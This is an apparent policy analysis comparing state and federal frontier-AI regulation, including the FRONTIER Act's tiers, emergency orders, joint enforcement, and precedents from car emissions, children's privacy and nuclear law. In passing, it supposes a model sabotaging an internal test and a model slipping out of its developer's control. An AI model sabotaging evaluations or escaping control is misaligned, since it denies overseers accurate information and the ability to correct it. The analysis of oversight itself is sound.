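According to the spillover argument, states will do too little about frontier risks even where they have the power to act. Most of the people California would protect by preventing a catastrophe live elsewhere, but Californians may lose jobs and tax revenue if safety rules slow down their AI companies.

Let B be the harm that a law prevents across the country and C its total cost, both per year. Let b be the share of the benefit that goes to one state's residents, and c the share of the cost that they bear. The country gains if

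B > C

but the state gains only if

bB > cC.

Suppose a strict law would prevent $600 million of expected harm a year and cost $180 million. The country would gain $420 million. About one in nine Americans lives in California, so if the harm is spread evenly, the state's share of the benefit would be $67 million. If half the cost falls on Californians, because so many developers are there, they would pay $90 million. California would therefore lose $23 million by passing the law, even though the country as a whole would gain.

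Massachusetts has about 2% of Americans, so its share of the $600 million benefit is $12 million. If its residents bear only 1% of the $180 million cost, they pay $1.8 million and the state gains $10.2 million. It would still gain $5 million if the law cost $700 million, even though the country would then lose $100 million. Spillovers can therefore lead a state with few developers to regulate too much, because outsiders pay most of the cost, and a state with many developers to regulate too little.

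The strongest counter-evidence is that California legislated despite having the most to lose. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, although they could have relied on the reports that California already required. Legislators may care about people in other states.

Still, the argument fits the kind of law that California passed. If, to use invented numbers, SB 53 prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $10 million, and Californians get $11 million of the benefit, the state comes out ahead even if it pays the whole cost. Governor Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 and signed the cheaper SB 53, while the strictest proposal passed the Massachusetts Senate. Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, however.

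Federal threats further weaken a state's incentive to pass the strict law. Missouri, with about 1.8% of Americans, would gain only $11 million a year from it, and even a small risk of losing federal broadband money could outweigh that gain.

A national regulator would count the benefits to all Americans, which is an advantage over fifty state legislatures. But Americans are about 4% of the world's people. If the harm from a stolen model were spread evenly across the world's population, India would suffer more than four times as much as the United States, and a regulator answering to American voters would have little reason to count the harm to India.

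## How could federal and state authorities enforce one standard together?

Congress could write one set of safety rules for frontier developers and let both federal and state authorities enforce them. The rules would reflect the danger to the whole country, and a state could still take a developer to court if the federal government did nothing. Several proposals in Congress would do some version of this. None has passed, and they differ on whether states could keep stricter rules.

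### From a moratorium to a floor

The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed in July 2025, included no federal rules to replace them. Bullock recounts that by then its supporters had cut it to five years, renamed it a "temporary pause" and tied it to new broadband money. Republicans tried again in November 2025 by adding preemption to the yearly defence bill, which Congress can hardly refuse to pass. That failed too, and President Trump signed his executive order a few weeks later.

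Bullock expected any later attempt to need real federal rules, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democratic support. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, fits that prediction. In it, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ban, accepted federal safety duties, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, accepted a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

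The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois: similar duties would apply nationally, and state attorneys general could still enforce them. The draft would preempt other laws outright, including AB 2013, California's law on training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet but "net-negative as written". No earlier preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so it was unclear how many state laws the draft would preempt. He thought it reasonable to preempt only the state laws that the federal rules would replace.

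The sponsors came closer to this in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Section 9 would bar state rules for AI developers on catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. But section 9 has no end date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years.

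In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

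Trahan went the other way on 19 November, with a revision that would let stricter state laws stand.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Power to enforce nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years, later five | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and licensed verifiers |
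| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Rules for developers on three catastrophic-risk subjects, permanently | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Some state laws; wording under revision | Unlicensed evaluators; court orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Weaker laws only | A federal minimum |

Other proposals are less developed. The press reported a Senate draft in September. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. The outline has no statutory wording for a court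 to interpret, so it can't settle exactly which state laws would survive.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. As of early December, public records show no committee vote. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Democrats are due to control both chambers after that, which should help supporters of a floor, but supporters will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump could also veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place.

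### What the FRONTIER Act would set up

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Public report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
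| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state does in any detail. The theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would any loss of control. OpenAI would therefore have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of learning about it. Each day of a continuing violation could cost a developer another $1 million, so hiding a theft for 60 days could cost $60 million.

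Revenue still matters too much in these tiers. A start-up that had spent $9 billion on AI but earned only $40 million wouldn't count as large, so it would need no safety framework or audit. If it used its model only internally, it wouldn't have to publish a report either.

The licensed organisations, called independent verification organisations, would go further than the auditors in Illinois by judging whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill counts them as good enough if they make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

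If an organisation finds, for example, that a developer's filter against biological weapons requests is too easy to evade, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do. The organisation then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill sets no penalty for ignoring the organisation's advice, though the Under Secretary's regulations might require corrective action. If the organisation thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

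The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, which no state official can do under the frontier laws. A provisional order could halt the training, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

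This power is open to abuse, because a developer couldn't bring an ordinary court challenge until the order became final. A Secretary who disliked a company could shut down its best model for weeks. Anthropic's draft would prevent this by making the government go to court first, but a stolen or uncontrollable model could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepared the case. The FRONTIER Act instead tries to limit misuse by making these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though a president could still restrict a model by giving some other reason.

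### Who could sue

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the verification organisations' assessments. Ohio's attorney general could then learn within days that a model had been stolen from a Californian developer. An attorney general who opted in could also sue for the same daily penalties that the federal government can seek, and for a court order requiring the developer to comply.

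Having more possible enforcers should make violations riskier for developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the federal attorney general would sue over 30% of violations like the 60-day concealment. The expected fine would be $18 million if courts imposed the maximum. If ten states had opted in, and each had a one in ten chance of suing when the federal government didn't, the chance that somebody would sue would be

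1 − 0.7 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.76

and the expected fine would be about $45 million. The real increase would be smaller, because all eleven offices would depend on the same reports, and a developer that hides a theft hides it from all of them.

But the federal government would have priority. A state would normally have to notify it before suing, and couldn't sue if the federal attorney general was already suing over the same violation. If the state had sued first, a later federal suit would suspend the state's case. The state could resume its case only if the federal one ended without a binding resolution on the merits.

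Suppose Ohio sues over the 60-day concealment and seeks $60 million. A federal attorney general friendly with the developer sues over the same conduct and settles for $100,000. The settlement would end Ohio's case if it counts as a binding resolution, as it probably would if a judge entered it as a final judgment. The Clean Air Act handles a similar problem better. It bars private groups from suing over a violation only while the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own case. Congress could give state attorneys general at least that much protection.

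### The case for a ceiling

The sponsors' main argument is uniformity. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, quotes him promising developers "clear rules of the road" and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferring uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". Uniformity would help developers little today because the three state frontier laws are so similar. It would help them more if states later adopted stricter and more varied requirements, such as the reviews the Massachusetts Senate has approved.

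Bullock's better argument for federal rules is that the federal government is far more capable of running a complicated programme. Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The law gives no state agency explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. He also notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal, general framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for frameworks.

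But it could do both under a floor. Bullock's argument shows why Congress should act, but doesn't by itself show why states should have to stop. The practical case for a ceiling is that Congress may not pass any federal rules without one, since many Republicans and companies want preemption more than they want safety duties. A supporter of strict oversight might reasonably choose the FRONTIER Act over another ten years of three state laws if those were the only options.

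A federal ceiling is also easier to justify for orders to stop a model, which would affect the whole country, than for lawsuits over a false incident report. Several states can sue over the same report without placing conflicting demands on the developer, because one accurate report would satisfy them all.

### The case for a floor

*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, opposes the June draft because it would put the federal government in charge of most oversight even though it has repeatedly failed to pass serious AI safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed some of the changes in July but still objected to the preemption clause. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* adds that the bill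 gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had at least banned retaliation against them. Section 9 doesn't list whistleblower protection among the subjects states would be barred from regulating, so California's protections would probably survive.

Much depends on the Commerce Department, which may lack the will and the funding to implement the FRONTIER Act. Bullock wrote in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill never mentions the existing federal testing centre and gives nearly all the work to the new Under Secretary. The June draft would have authorised money for the centre, but the FRONTIER Act authorises no budget for the Under Secretary, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

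Section 9 of the bill has no delayed start, so states would apparently have to stop enforcing their rules on the day the president signed it. But developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. For up to six months, a developer might not have to report a stolen model to any regulator, though it would still have to warn the police if lives were in danger. Congress could easily fix this by letting each state rule stand until the matching federal duty begins.

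Section 9 also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties that replace the state laws begin at 10^26 operations. Suppose a company trains a specialised biology model with 10^25 operations, and the model turns out to be good at designing viruses. The Act would put no duties on the company, and no state could require it to disclose its tests for catastrophic risk. The current state laws don't cover such a model either, but today a state could amend its law. Under the Act, the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

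California might still argue that SB 53 survives because Section 9 bars laws that impose "new substantive obligations" and SB 53's obligations predate the bill. That argument would probably fail, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets. But a court might have to settle the question, and developers would face the legal uncertainty that preemption is supposed to remove.

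### Who decides that a state law is more protective?

Under a federal floor, someone has to compare state and federal laws, which can be hard when each is stricter in different areas. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 on incident deadlines, stolen weights and audits. SB 53 has whistleblower rules that the FRONTIER Act lacks, and it requires safety frameworks from some developers that the federal bill would exempt. For example, a company that had $600 million in revenue last year and had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need a safety framework under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act.

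Congress could tell courts to compare the laws provision by provision. The company would then follow the federal deadline for incidents and California's rule on frameworks. This works when both laws require the same kind of thing and one requires more.

Joint enforcement works badly when people disagree about whether a rule makes anyone safer. For example, Massachusetts's proposed reviews would be more frequent than the FRONTIER Act's, but OpenAI says the reviews would delay models that protect against cyberattacks. A rule that made developers publish their complete test results would help researchers check a company's claims, but it could also help thieves.

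A court could decide such questions, but it might take years, and its judges might know little about AI. A federal agency would be faster, but supporters of a floor want protection from that agency in particular. If the state decided for itself, it could call any rule protective.

### California's car standards

Under the Clean Air Act, California first judges whether its standards for new cars are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. If it decides they are, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant a waiver from preemption unless it finds that California's judgement was arbitrary, that the state doesn't need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that carmakers can't reasonably comply in time.

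This arrangement has worked well when the national regulator was merely slow or inattentive. The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers. California also has its own laboratory and engineers, who helped expose Volkswagen in 2015. Volkswagen had sold nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests, and the EPA had approved them for years. A state with only the right to sue would have been much less likely to discover the cheating.

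The waiver system has worked less well when the federal government was hostile to it. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008, then granted it in 2009 after a new president took office. It withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025, Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three more waivers, although the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the special procedure Congress used did not apply to waivers. California and ten other states sued.

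In 2008, the EPA refused California a waiver, reasoning that climate change affects the whole country and so California had no extraordinary conditions of its own. If an AI law copied this wording, a federal official could make the same argument about catastrophic risk from frontier models. An AI waiver should therefore depend on whether a state's rule is protective and workable, not on whether the state's problem is unusual.

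### Children's privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) is the closest model for the FRONTIER Act's opt-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes rules on how websites may collect data from children under 13, and both the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce them. A state must normally notify the FTC before suing, and it can't start a case over a violation that the FTC is already suing over. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, COPPA doesn't suspend a case that the state started first.

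States have occasionally used this power. In 2018 New York obtained $4.95 million from the company that owned AOL, then the largest penalty under COPPA. In 2019 New York and the FTC together obtained $170 million from Google over YouTube, with $34 million going to New York. If the FTC lost interest in children's privacy, a determined state could continue to enforce the law.

But states can't do much about weak federal rules. The FTC revised its COPPA rules in 2013 but not again until 2025, while children moved to smartphones and new kinds of apps. In the meantime, attorneys general could enforce the old rules but couldn't update them. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would depend on whatever minimum standards the Under Secretary wrote.

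COPPA violations are also easier for outsiders to find. A researcher can install a children's game and record what data it sends, but nobody outside a frontier developer can check whether a model sabotaged an internal test. A state can therefore do little with its right to sue unless it has the confidential reports. Trahan's office says joint enforcement means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". That is true of lawsuits but less true of information, because the Under Secretary would still receive the reports first and write the procedures for sharing them.

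### Nuclear agreement states

Nuclear law divides regulation between federal and state authorities by type of danger. Since 1959, the federal government has been able to sign agreements that let states take over regulation of many radioactive materials, such as those in hospitals and industrial equipment. About 40 states have signed one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still regulates nuclear power plants, and it reviews each state's programme every few years. It can take back the powers it has handed over. In 2013 it put Georgia's programme on probation.

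These agreements protect the public from a weak state regulator, but supporters of a floor worry about the opposite problem. For the most dangerous facilities, the federal government has set a ceiling on how strict states can be. Minnesota tried to limit a power plant's radioactive discharges much more strictly than federal rules did. A federal appeals court struck down the state's limits in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1972.

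The federal regulator at the time, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to both promote nuclear power and make it safe. Critics thought this made it too lenient, and Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. Minnesota had no legal way to protect its residents in the meantime, though public pressure helped, since the commission proposed far tighter limits of its own in 1971. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, because its main purpose is to promote American business. If Congress wants a ceiling for frontier AI, it has a good reason to put the regulator outside Commerce.

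Even in nuclear law, the ceiling left states some power. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because its stated purpose was economic. In 1984 the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law to the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium. The FRONTIER Act would likewise preserve generally applicable laws, so California could probably continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI.

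Agreements of this kind would be hard to copy for frontier models, because thousands of hospitals have radioactive materials but there are only a handful of frontier developers, mostly in California. A federal agency could still pay California to inspect developers in San Francisco, but forty other states would have no developers to inspect.

### California's own offer

California's SB 53 already allows a form of joint enforcement without Congress's permission. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting duty. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53, and California's attorney general can seek a state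 penalty.

California compares the laws and decides whether the federal rule is good enough, and the office must withdraw the designation if the rule no longer is. Weak federal enforcement would matter less, because California could punish the violation itself and a federal suit would not automatically suspend its case. The developer would still have only one deadline to meet.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would probably qualify, since it is faster than California's 15-day rule and covers thefts that have hurt nobody. But SB 53 doesn't require that reports made under the federal rule also go to California. If a developer reported only to the federal government, California's emergency office might never hear about an incident unless federal officials shared the report. California would therefore need the FRONTIER Act's opt-in, or something like it, before it could safely accept the federal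 rule.

The arrangement also covers only incident reports, so California would keep enforcing its own rules on safety frameworks. Illinois's broader version could let the FRONTIER Act substitute for the whole Illinois Act, since the federal bill includes audits. All of this depends on Congress setting a minimum standard that states can exceed. Section 9 as introduced would override California's reporting duty, along with the clause that lets the state enforce a federal one.
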